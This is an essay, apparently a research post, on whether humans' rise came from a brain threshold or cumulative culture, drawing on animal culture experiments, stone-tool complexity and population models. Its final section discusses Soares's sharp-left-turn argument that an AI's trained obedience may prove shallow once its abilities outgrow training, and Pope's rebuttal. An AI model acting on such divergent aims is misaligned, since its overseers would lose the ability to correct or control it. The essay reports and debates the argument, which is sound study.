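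Most of what humans have achieved therefore required both individual reasoning and inherited knowledge. We cannot tell from these experiments how good the reasoning had to be, because every participant was a modern human. Chimpanzees that crack nuts choose heavier hammers for fresh nuts than for dry ones, so they too have some understanding of how objects behave.

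## Cumulative culture in other animals

Chimpanzees that crack nuts may owe the skill to their own problem-solving or to many generations of copying. Pope's account requires that other species lost nearly everything they learned, or at least stopped adding to it. Each species that preserves its learning but builds nothing like a civilisation strengthens Kulveit's objection. If some animals also improve on what they learn from earlier generations, accumulation alone cannot have set humans apart.

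### What an ape could invent alone

In 2009 Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello proposed that ape traditions fall within a "zone of latent solutions", the set of behaviours that members of a species can each invent alone in suitable conditions. On this view, a young chimpanzee goes where others are feeding, notices that they handle stones and nuts, and works out for itself how to crack the nuts with the stones. Every adult in the group may end up with the same habit even though none copied the technique. *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) restates the hypothesis that ape cultures consist largely or solely of such behaviours. If that is right, ape culture cannot accumulate far, because no tradition can go beyond what a single ape could reinvent.

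The main support comes from captive apes. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) list cases in which captive chimpanzees with no relevant experience began to crack nuts or scoop algae, and gorillas worked out how to eat nettles. These cases show that apes can acquire such skills without copying, but wild apes may still copy them.

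In *Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*, Koops and colleagues (2022) tested wild chimpanzees at Seringbara in Guinea, who do not crack nuts although some of their neighbours do. The researchers put out palm nuts with stones, an intact bunch of palm fruit, nuts already cracked open, and nuts from another kind of tree, also with stones. Parties of chimpanzees visited 35 times and explored the materials 11 times, but none of the chimpanzees cracked a nut.

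Only about 20 chimpanzees took part, and van Leeuwen and colleagues note that the animals may not have wanted the nuts. If one chimpanzee in ten could invent nut cracking in these conditions, a sample of 20 would contain no inventor about 12 per cent of the time. Rare invention would do little to support the hypothesis, though, because the hypothesis has to explain how nut cracking becomes common in a group without copying.

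Other evidence is no more decisive. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* reports that none of its subjects cracked nuts with tools either. A chimpanzee called Mawa cracked nuts with tools in an earlier experiment, but she did it so quickly that the experimenters assumed she had done it before. Wild chimpanzees in West Africa and Cameroon may have invented the skill separately, but the evidence from Cameroon consists of sounds that researchers heard and tools they collected, which people could have left.

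### Learning a skill that nobody had invented

In a stricter test, researchers first check that animals do not invent a skill on their own, then introduce an animal that already has it. Two teams published experiments of this kind on the same day in March 2024.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box with sugar water under a rotating lid. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push the red tab that turned the lid. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third for 24 days, longer than any of 49 bees in an earlier study had spent foraging. No bee opened a box. Thirteen bees from two colonies had learned to open an easier, one-step box within 12 days.

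The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward under the blue tab. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps after foraging beside a demonstrator for up to 13 hours, without a reward for the first step. All five learners had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and none of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned. If technique made no difference, the chance that all five learners had squeezing partners would be about 8 per cent. A bee that follows closely behind a squeezing partner makes much the same movement, so bees may be able to pass on a skill accurately without imitating as people do.

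Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. Their machine released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while inserting the ball, and pushed it shut. In three months none of them did this, although about 75 balls lay nearby and each group once broke off the lid and ate the peanuts inside. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 4 more chimpanzees in one group and 10 in the other learned the skill. A model based on who had watched whom fitted the order in which they learned far better than a model in which each worked it out alone. Watching was not always enough, since one chimpanzee saw 406 successes and never learned the skill, although another learned it after seeing nine.

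The chimpanzees acquired from others a skill that 66 animals had failed to find in three months. A supporter of latent solutions could reply that watching showed them only that the balls mattered, and that they worked out the rest. The experiment cannot fully exclude this. Copying also has limits. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary did not learn to make or use such tools from human demonstrations.

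In both of the 2024 experiments, people devised the skill and trained the first animal to use it. The results show that bees and chimpanzees can learn skills from others that they are unlikely to discover alone, but not that a population would develop such a skill without human help or go on to improve it.

### Traditions that outlive their inventors

Sticks and stems rot, so it is hard to know whether wild apes have improved their tools. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues used genes to reconstruct the history in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*. Female chimpanzees move to a new community when they mature, so DNA can show which communities were once in contact. According to Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation*, the team compared DNA from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities with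 a map of 15 foraging behaviours. The genetic links went back as far as 15,000 years.

Toolsets were related to past contact, but the simplest behaviours, which need no tools, were not. In one toolset, from the Congo region, chimpanzees dig down to a termite nest with a strong stick and then fish in the tunnel with a plant stem whose end they have frayed into a brush. University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* reports that genes also indicated past contact between sites that had a toolset and sites that had a simpler version of it. This suggests that chimpanzees made toolsets by adding to older tools.

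If the pattern came from habitats or inherited tendencies that related communities share, one would expect a similar pattern for the simple behaviours. Still, 15 behaviours is a small sample, and the researchers inferred the order of development rather than observing it. They think chimpanzee culture remained at an early stage because communities had so little contact, and that greater movement between groups let early humans develop their culture further. That fits Henrich's model, in which a skill improves only if enough people can learn from one another.

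Other species have long-lived traditions too. The anthropologist Eli Elster notes in UC Davis' *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* that swamp sparrows appear to have used the same song syllables for centuries. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* reports that migration routes in a bighorn sheep population over 200 years old were twice as efficient as those in populations that people had established within the past 35 years.

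So Pope's original claim that an animal's learning is lost when it dies is wrong for many species, though it is nearly true of bumblebees. Their colonies last only a year in temperate regions, and the young queens that survive may have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers.

### What young orangutans learn to eat

An animal may also depend on others for the breadth of what it knows, even if it could discover any single item alone. Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials*, studied this in wild Sumatran orangutans. They used 12 years of observations to simulate how a young orangutan learns its diet, up to the age of 15. By then it has visited about 148,000 feeding patches. An adult eats about 248 foods, and the researchers counted 223 as an adult-like diet. They ran 250 simulations for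 each condition:

| What the young orangutan could do | Reached an adult-like diet by 15 | Average number of foods at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel with others, feed close to them and watch them closely | 78% | 226 |
| Travel with others and feed close to them | 2% | 214 |
| Travel with others at a distance | 0% | 154 |

The percentages exaggerate the effect of close watching, because losing 12 foods moves the average from just above the cut-off to just below it. The loss of 72 foods in the last row is more impressive. A hungry orangutan might recover some of those foods by exploring more than usual, which the simulation does not allow, although exploring alone would also bring a greater risk of poisoning. Most of what the young learn this way is simple information about what is edible. The simulation is good evidence that individuals depend on inherited knowledge, but it does not show that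 this knowledge has improved over the generations.

### Pigeons that fly straighter

Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, directly observed homing pigeons improving their routes over generations. They released the birds 8.6 kilometres from home. In each of ten chains, one bird flew home 12 times alone, then 12 times with a newcomer. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with another newcomer, and continued this way for five generations. By the end, the routes were 1.2 kilometres shorter than those of the first generation. Birds that made all 60 flights alone shortened their routes by only 50 metres, and pairs that stayed together did not shorten theirs at all.

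Sasaki and Biro suggested that the pigeons kept changes that worked and dropped those that did not. *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* (Banerjee, Francisco and Kao, 2026) makes this less likely. It simulated seven ways two birds might combine their routes, and only simple averaging matched both the lengths of the real routes and the influence of each bird. If two pigeons stray in different directions, a route halfway between theirs will usually be straighter, and neither has to recognise that it is better. Averaging also quickly shrinks the contribution of a chain's early members. The fifth bird supplies half of the final route, the fourth a quarter and the first only a sixteenth.

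Pigeons therefore meet some common criteria for cumulative culture, but by a process that would not take them much further. Averaging works for navigation because the birds err in different directions and the best route lies between the ones they take. It would never produce a hammer, because averaging the shapes of stones without handles would not add a handle.

### Whether animals' channels are full

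Pope replied to Kulveit that other species' channels for passing on learning already carry about as much as they can. The pigeons fit this, because a route cannot improve once it is straight. The orangutans may fit it too. Researchers identified 262 foods at the site, and a typical adult's diet includes 248 of them, so a youngster that learns that diet has little left to learn from its neighbours about what to eat.

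The bumblebees and the sanctuary chimpanzees are exceptions. Nobody has confirmed any culture in wild bumblebees of this species, yet a third of the observer bees learned a skill that no untrained bee discovered. The chimpanzees took up the drawer technique once one group member knew it. Both species could learn more from others than they had been learning, but they lacked an invention worth passing on. Bridges and colleagues suggest that wild bees have neither the opportunity nor the need for such skills.

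A weaker form of Pope's claim is still plausible, because forgetting could stop a species' knowledge from growing well before its members reach the limit of what they can learn. If so, Kulveit is right that capacity was not the main obstacle, at least for these species. Pope's overhang is also less distinctive if even bees have an unused ability to learn from others.

### An open-ended culture

*Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal culture and with non-genetic inheritance, such as the effects of a mother's condition on her young. Morgan and Feldman conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. After considering seven other explanations for what sets human culture apart, they settle on the open-ended range of what people can pass on. Morgan explains in SciTechDaily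 that the other systems also accumulate changes but eventually reach constraints and stop. Models in which accurate copying is essential could still be right, since it can be necessary without being unique to humans.

In the UC Davis article, Elster describes two senses of open-endedness. One is breadth, since human culture covers clothing, manners and stories as well as food and mating. The other is the ability to get past limits like the one that stops chimpanzees from biting a branch to a finer point. For example, someone who ties a nut-cracking stone to a stick can hit harder than with the stone alone, and can then put handles on cutting and throwing tools.

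Chimpanzee culture is broader than researchers used to think. The Max Planck Society's *Overlooked breadth of chimpanzee culture* reports nearly 70 behaviours that chimpanzees in one Ugandan community seem to learn from one another, including ways of playing and caring for wounds.

Their calls are also more flexible. In 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported that wild bonobos combine calls, and that one call sometimes modifies the other's meaning, much as an adjective modifies a noun. Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues found the same year that some pairs of chimpanzee calls have a meaning that neither call has alone. These findings weaken Ngo's statement that no other animal has even a rudimentary language. But 12 calls make at most 144 ordered pairs, whereas a speaker can keep extending a sentence. Neither finding shows that apes use calls to teach a skill or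 to describe something out of sight.

Morgan and Feldman also propose that open-endedness has a basis in how people think. If they are right, the decisive difference lies at least partly in individual minds, as the threshold view holds, though it could still have developed gradually. If open-endedness comes instead from language or contact between groups, the difference fits the accumulation view better.

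Nobody has yet agreed on how to measure it. For breadth, researchers could adapt the method that Howard-Spink and colleagues used for diets. The number of foods they recorded rose with the time they spent watching and then levelled off, and they fitted a curve of this form to estimate the total:

foods recorded = *M* × *h*/(*K* + *h*)

Here *h* is the amount of observation, *M* is the total that the curve approaches, and *K* is the amount of observation needed to record half of *M*. The same calculation could estimate how many learned behaviours a community has. Over the generations, *M* would keep rising if the culture were open-ended and level off if it were closed.

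Present evidence cannot distinguish an animal culture that has stopped growing from one that grows very slowly, because studies have been too short. If a chimpanzee community gained one lasting behaviour every 500 years on average, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance of one appearing during a 50-year study. The claim that only human culture is open-ended is therefore less secure than the claim that human culture is far broader.

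Researchers could measure the ability to get past limits by counting how many different tasks each component serves, and checking whether that number increases. A handle, for example, is used in axes, spears and brushes. Stone tools last long enough for archaeologists to apply this measure to human ancestors and look for when the number began to rise.

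## When human technology began to accelerate

Archaeologists can often date stone tools, so researchers can test the two explanations against the order of events. If a change in the brain made humans so capable, technology should have begun to advance soon after that change, and mainly in the species that underwent it. If knowledge accumulated through culture, technology should have advanced slowly at first, then faster as populations grew and came into contact. The test is imperfect because a change in the brain's wiring may leave no mark on a skull, and because better technology also lets populations grow.

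### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the complexity of stone tools by counting the distinct steps in making them. An earlier version of the work, Paige's *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), lists 33 possible steps, including striking the stone with a hard hammer, turning it to strike from another side, and heating it so that it flakes more easily. Each step counts once, however often the maker repeats it. According to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, a 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia took three steps, and a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19.

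The researchers used three baselines to judge which tools hominins could have made without cumulative culture:

- **Chimpanzee tools.** The brush-tipped stems that chimpanzees in the Congo region use to fish for termites take six steps, including fraying the end and clipping the stem to length. Cracking nuts takes two.
- **Random flaking.** Mark Moore and Yinika Perston had a skilled knapper strike flakes from randomly chosen points on a stone, with no plan for the result. Some of the stones came to resemble hand-axes or carefully prepared cores, and the most complex took five steps.
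- **Beginners' tools.** People who had never worked stone tried to make tools in experiments.

The baselines ranged from one to six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Tools made before 1.8 million years ago stayed within that range. From then until about 600,000 years ago they took four to seven steps, and afterwards the number rose quickly, to more than ten in many cases. Paige's dissertation gives the figures for its 56 toolmaking sequences:

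| Period | Sequences | Fewest steps | Median | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to about 770,000 years ago | 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| About 770,000 to 12,000 years ago | 28 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Last 12,000 years | 16 | 6 | 11.5 | 19 |

The date of 600,000 years ago depends on how far a tool must exceed the baseline. In the dissertation, Paige treated the first tools to exceed it, even by a single step, as a sign that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. The 2024 study had more data and based its date on when tools became significantly more complex than the baselines.

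The dissertation also has few early sequences, with about one for every 210,000 years before 770,000 years ago and one for every 17,500 years since. If one early tradition in ten had been unusually complex, a random sample of 12 would have missed all of them 28 per cent of the time. Sparse early sampling helps explain why the most complex tools are recent, but it does less to explain why the median doubled, since a larger sample does not by itself raise the median. Paige first estimated that complexity began to rise faster between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago. Allowing for errors in dating and counting stretched that range back to 2.7 million years ago, and removing most of the recent sites to balance the sample made it more uncertain still. So tools did become more complex, but the date when the increase sped up is not well established.

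Cumulative culture may also be older than its earliest evidence in stone tools. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that people could have developed ropes, nets or wooden structures earlier without leaving a trace. The chimpanzee baseline of six steps may also be too high. Gunasekaram and colleagues suspect that chimpanzees built up their termite-fishing tools over generations, in which case the six steps already include some cumulative culture. But the simplest tools probably needed none. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* reports that untrained people given stones and a box to cut open reinvented the basic techniques by themselves.

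### Brain growth beside the tool record

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) divides the history of brain size into four phases. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed fairly steady until about 700,000 years ago and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. The last period of growth began close to when Paige and Perreault see tools becoming complex. This overlap is the best chronological evidence for a biological cause.

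This evidence is not conclusive, because brains grew for 500,000 years in the earlier phase while toolmaking came to involve only a few more steps. Püschel and colleagues also dispute that brain growth came in bursts separated by long pauses. If culture and brains drove each other's growth, both should have increased together, whichever grew first. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed how people would have had to pass on 103 Stone Age practices. They conclude that by at least 600,000 years ago people could explain things openly to one another, perhaps with gestures and speech. Better teaching could therefore account for the more complex tools, whether or not reasoning also improved.

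Other measures of technology changed at different times. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) points out that toolmakers got steadily more cutting edge from each kilogram of stone until the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of the Neanderthals, but improved little after that. Blades later became narrower and thinner, as people increasingly used them as parts of larger tools. A single leap in reasoning would not obviously produce this pattern, although some skills may have taken longer than others to benefit from such a leap.

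Brain size alone is also a poor guide to toolmaking. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until roughly 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 ml. A chimpanzee's brain is close to that size. The species' ancestors may have had larger brains and more complex traditions, but its own brain was evidently large enough to maintain some of those traditions.

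### Whether Neanderthal technology stood still

A common claim is that Neanderthals made the same tools for half a million years. If so, their culture did not accumulate even though their brains were larger than those of living people, and something special must have happened in the brains of *Homo sapiens*.

The claim is wrong about the tools. *The Mousterian in North-Western Tuscany* reports that toolmakers in Neanderthal Europe adopted methods of planned flaking from about 300,000 to 250,000 years ago. In the best-known method, Levallois, the maker shapes a core so that the next blow removes a flake of a chosen form. *Deep-rooted Indian Middle Palaeolithic* describes how such methods developed gradually from older hand-axe industries in Europe, Africa and India, where different hominin species probably used them.

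Neanderthals also made glue, including tar distilled from birch bark. *Ochre-based compound adhesives at the Mousterian type-site document complex cognition* describes a glue from Le Moustier in France that contained ochre, a mineral pigment. Mixing ingredients for a purpose suggests planning. Tar by itself is weaker evidence because it can condense on a flat stone when bark happens to burn next to it, as Schmidt and Tennie (2024) point out in *Problems with two recent Petri net analyses of Neanderthal adhesive technology*.

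Paige compared Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* toolmaking directly. Six Neanderthal sequences took 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5. Eleven *Homo sapiens* sequences from before 12,000 years ago took 7 to 15, with a median of 10. Only a large difference would show up in so few cases. Paige also counted the kinds of stone technology at 122 sites and found a median of 8 for *Homo sapiens* and 6.5 for Neanderthals and their close relatives. Paige calls this difference insignificant, but the reported p-value of 0.02 is significant by the usual standard. The difference could be partly due to timing, since Neanderthals died out about 28,000 years before the *Homo sapiens* sample ends.

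Contact may explain some of the Neanderthals' progress. In *Did Levallois tools make Neanderthals human?*, Hawks discusses the geneticist David Reich's proposal that people from Africa who mixed with Neanderthals about 250,000 years ago brought new techniques with them. Planned flaking spread slowly and unevenly in Europe, which makes a single introduction less likely. Either way, if *Homo sapiens* crossed a threshold that Neanderthals did not, it made little difference to the complexity of stone tools for most of the time the two species coexisted. Their common ancestor could still have crossed a threshold earlier, which would better fit the similarity between their tools.

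### A human revolution or a gradual build-up

The archaeologist Richard Klein argues that the decisive change came only about 50,000 years ago. Art, ornaments, carefully shaped bone tools and rapidly changing toolkits then became common, a combination that archaeologists call behavioural modernity. Because skulls had looked modern long before then, Klein suggests that a genetic mutation reorganised the brain, perhaps making fully modern language possible. This is the most testable version of the threshold view because it gives a date for the change.

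Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks answered in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that the change looks abrupt only in Europe, where people arrived with skills they had developed elsewhere. In Africa, blades, pigments, bone tools and long-distance transport of materials appear one at a time, at widely separated sites, over more than 200,000 years. Later finds have mostly supported them:

- About 300,000 years ago, people at Olorgesailie in Kenya used pigments and obtained obsidian, a volcanic glass, from sources tens of kilometres away.
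- At least 142,000 years ago, people at Bizmoune Cave in Morocco wore shell beads.
- About 100,000 years ago, people at Blombos Cave in South Africa mixed ochre paint in abalone shells. Some 25,000 years later, others at the same cave engraved patterns on pieces of ochre.

*78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* (Shipton, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern at one site in Kenya's coastal forest. Toolkits changed about 67,000 years ago, and new practices then appeared and disappeared, with no single revolution. In southern Africa, the finely worked stone points of the Still Bay industry lasted only from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago, according to Key. A beneficial mutation in the brain would probably not disappear after 7,000 years, but a small population can easily lose a skill.

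Genetic evidence is another problem for Klein. The ancestors of the Khoe-San peoples of southern Africa began to separate from those of other living people well over 100,000 years ago, yet all living peoples have full language and art. A later mutation for these abilities would have had to spread between populations that seldom mixed. An older shared ability is a simpler explanation, though a strongly favoured gene might have spread that way.

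Klein's critics cannot entirely dismiss the later change. Colagè and d'Errico cite Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether symbolic objects seem more common after 45,000 years ago only because recent objects survive better, and found that the increase was real. However, Colagè and d'Errico place an important change in language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, long before Klein's date. They also warn that a lack of symbolic objects does not prove a lack of ability, since some living African foragers move often, use perishable materials and might leave little for archaeologists to find. The evidence is consistent with people having the abilities early and using them more widely later.

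### Population size and contact

Growing populations could explain why people began to use old abilities more. Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas tested this in 2009 by extending Henrich's model of population size and skill to many groups with migration between them. In their simulations, skills accumulated more readily when groups lived closer together or exchanged more migrants. From genetic estimates of past populations, Powell and his colleagues calculated that Africa became as densely settled about 100,000 years ago as Europe was 45,000 years ago, when art and ornaments became common there. The African date is close to that of the Blombos finds. But such estimates are very uncertain, and the beads from Morocco, which archaeologists dated after this study, are over 40,000 years too old to match that date.

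Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that the longest known distances over which people moved stone rose about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres by the coldest part of the last Ice Age, some 20,000 years ago. These maximum distances don't show how far people typically moved stone, or whether they traded it or carried it the whole way themselves.

Tasmania is the most disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago, leaving a population of perhaps 4,000. Over the following millennia, Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and catching fish. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool, many fewer than mainland Australians. Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmania had too few people to sustain the harder skills. The anthropologist Dwight Read and other critics answer that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their surroundings. Tasmanians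 may have found seals and shellfish more rewarding than fish, and may have had little use for bone awls if they wore loose skins. The Polar Inuit are a clearer example of loss, because they started making kayaks and bows again as soon as somebody taught them how.

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd made a broader comparison by counting the types of tool that ten Pacific island societies used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. A line fitted to all ten societies implies that a population ten times larger had a little under twice as many types of tool, and the relationship remains without Hawaii. Contact may have mattered as well. Yap, which had frequent contact with other islands, had 43 types for about 4,800 people, while Manus, which had less contact, had only 28 for 13,000. However, the well-connected Trobriand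 Islands had just 19, and ten societies are too few to separate contact from other differences between islands.

In 2016, Krist Vaesen and three colleagues published a critique whose title states its conclusion, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They made several objections:

- In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, not from the most skilled person.
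- Population size predicts the number of tools fairly well among farmers and fishers, but not among hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits depend more on climate and the risk of going hungry.
- Nobody knows prehistoric population sizes well enough to match them with changes in technology.

Henrich and several co-authors replied that the relevant number is how many people share ideas, which a count of one group's members does not measure. A hunter-gatherer band of 30 may learn from hundreds of people in other bands. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists can rarely tell who learned from whom. *Complexity and technological evolution* notes that laboratory experiments have tested whether larger groups are better at keeping a complex technology, but not whether larger groups make it more complex.

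More people and more contact plausibly sped up technology in the Stone Age, but this is unproven. The evidence is better for the period after the last Ice Age, when rising seas separated several large populations for about 10,000 years. The economist Michael Kremer pointed out in 1993 that by 1500, the larger populations had more advanced technology. Africa and Eurasia together had the most advanced, then the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. These regions also differed in their plants, animals and climate, so population size was not the only possible cause.

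### Farming and the two-jumps objection

Farming began in south-west Asia, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea within about 5,000 years of each other. If each had started at a random time in the last 50,000 years, the chance of all five starting so close together would be about one in 2,000. The likely common cause is the change in climate at the end of the Ice Age. In 2001, Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger pointed to steadier weather and to a rise in carbon dioxide, which crops need to grow. Its level in the air rose from about 190 parts per million to about 270 as the ice retreated.

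People had some of the knowledge needed for farming before the climate warmed. At Ohalo II, a camp beside the Sea of Galilee, people gathered and ground wild wheat and barley 23,000 years ago, more than 10,000 years before anyone nearby depended on crops. The warmer climate gave people with this kind of knowledge a chance to do more with it.

A commenter on Pope's essay objected that humans have had at least two sharp left turns, one at behavioural modernity and another at farming. The commenter suspected that human intelligence explained both, rather than the particular mechanism Pope describes. If culture released the brain's wasted learning only once, it is unclear why a second jump followed.

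The gradual African record weakens the objection, because the first jump may have been a slow build-up. Farming is harder to explain away. Pope could answer that it greatly increased the number of people who could live in one place, store food and specialise, and so sped up accumulation that had begun long before. World population gives a rough idea of the change. The figures are estimates that Kremer used, and the earliest are little more than guesses:

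| Period | Population at start | Population at end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 to 12,000 years ago | 1 million | 4 million | 145,000 years |
| 12,000 years ago to AD 1 | 4 million | 170 million | 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1800 | 170 million | 900 million | 750 years |
| 1800 to 1990 | 900 million | 5.3 billion | 74 years |

In Kremer's model, a larger population produces more ideas, which allow the population to grow further, so the doubling time should halve whenever the population doubles. Between the first period and the last, the typical population rose about 1,100-fold and the doubling time fell about 2,000-fold, so the model gets the overall acceleration roughly right. It fits poorly at the start of farming, when the typical population rose 13-fold but growth became nearly 80 times as fast. Farming sped up growth by more than the increase in population explains.

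So the commenter is right that Pope's mechanism does not explain the second jump. A threshold in the brain does not explain the jump's timing either, since humans had probably had the ability to farm for tens of thousands of years by then.

### Recent evolution

People did continue to evolve after farming began. Key gives the example of West African farmers who cleared forest, which brought more mosquitoes and malaria. Natural selection then favoured the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria.

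Ancient DNA suggests many such changes occurred. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the last 14,000 years with that of people living there today. They found 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably changed how common a variant was. Some of the changes involved sets of variants that today are associated with higher scores on intelligence tests and more years of schooling.

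This weakens the assumption that brains stayed the same after farming began. But estimates of the variants' effects come from studies of people in modern industrial societies, and the researchers say it is unclear which traits were useful in the past. A variant linked to schooling today may have spread because it improved health. The study also covers only one part of the world, and farming arose independently in others. Selection that came after farming began cannot have caused farming, though it could have affected what farmers' descendants did later.

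Ancient DNA cannot yet provide the same test for the period that matters most to the threshold view. Key notes that almost no DNA survives from the African Stone Age, so researchers cannot track how the relevant genes changed between 300,000 and 50,000 years ago.

### Fast for evolution, slow for culture

How sudden the rise of human capability looks depends on the unit of time. Paige divided the tool record into blocks of 100,000 years, and farming, writing, industry and spaceflight all fall within the last eighth of the most recent block. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite an estimate that bursts of change shorter than about 10,000 years can't be detected in most fossil deposits.

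But 10,000 years is about 500 human generations. Farmers in south-west Asia grew crops for more than 6,000 years before scribes at Uruk began to write, and most of those farmers would have seen little difference between their tools and their grandparents'. Knowledge could pass from parents to children hundreds of times, with small improvements along the way, in what a palaeontologist would see as an instant. A jump in the fossil or stone record therefore sets only an upper limit on how long a change took, and for the older record that limit is often tens of thousands of years.

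## Whether the human case is evidence about AI

A rise in ability that took hundreds of generations can still look like a sudden jump on a long enough timescale, and Nate Soares thinks AI will make a similar jump. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that some team will build an AI whose abilities extend far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and to threaten the whole world more or less alone. Nobody would have to train it for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering.

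### What Soares takes from human evolution

Soares uses human evolution to support two parts of his argument, one of which is about capability. Critics objected that before a small team could build a highly capable AI, a larger organisation would have a slightly worse one and could use it to keep any single system in check. Soares answered that natural selection is the only real example of a process that developed intelligence, and that although it worked continuously, the records for airspeed, altitude and cargo rose sharply once humans arrived.

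The other part is about alignment. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and so gave people hunger, desire and other feelings that tended to produce surviving children. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their aim, but invented condoms and went on enjoying food. Soares expects an AI's good behaviour in training to be equally shallow. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking because the same simple logic underlies them all, which he compares to a well that learners slide into from any side. He sees nothing similar that would pull an AI's aims towards those of its makers. A company might therefore train an AI to follow instructions in video games, to let its operators remove it from a game and to answer moral questions well. It might then decide that alignment was easy, shortly before the AI's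 abilities outgrew that training.

None of this requires an AI to rewrite its own code. Soares notes that humans are more capable than other animals even though they cannot redesign their own brains.

Flight records are an odd measure of intelligence, though. People first flew in balloons in the 1780s, with brains much like those of people tens of thousands of years earlier, so the records reflect what engineers had inherited at least as much as how well they could think. Soares mentions the reply that humans owe their power to culture and that nothing inside an existing culture could repeat their rise, but he declines to argue the point.

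### Pope's conditional

Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is largely a detailed version of that reply. Pope argues there that if we understand the mechanism behind the human rise, and AI development lacks it, then nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. He imagines engineers who hear that cars from an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. They find that the company was run by insane space clowns who used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from the explosions, and would be foolish to add armour between the driver and the wheels.

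The conditional is hard to dispute, but its first premise is doubtful. Wasted learning may have been necessary for humans to become so capable, but it does not explain why chimpanzees, which had as much of it, did not. Pope makes a stronger case for the second premise, which concerns how people train AI.

A developer who copied evolution's method would train millions of small networks from scratch, delete each one, and use the outcome to adjust the design slightly. Developers get better results by putting most of their computing power into one large model. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from test models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Pope doubts that all of the company's tuning used as much as the final training run. Researchers have also tried placing a fast learner inside a slower one. One method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times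 more computing power on the inner learner. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

Developers waste some effort by training each new model from scratch, but each model uses several times more computing power than the last. If every model uses *k* times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/(*k* − 1) of the newest one's total. Perfect reuse of all past training would add 11 per cent to that total with tenfold growth, 50 per cent with threefold growth, and only 100 per cent even with doubling. Pope puts the corresponding gain for humans at about a billionfold.

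### How much the human jump should change a forecast

Replying to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, Pope restated the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Suppose that general causes of sudden jumps, common to powerful learning processes, either exist or do not. If they exist, the human jump was certain. If they do not, culture alone would have produced it with probability *q*. Someone who gave general causes a probability *p* beforehand should, after learning of the human jump, raise it to:

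*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

| Probability of general causes beforehand | After the jump, if *q* = 0.1 | If *q* = 0.6 | If *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

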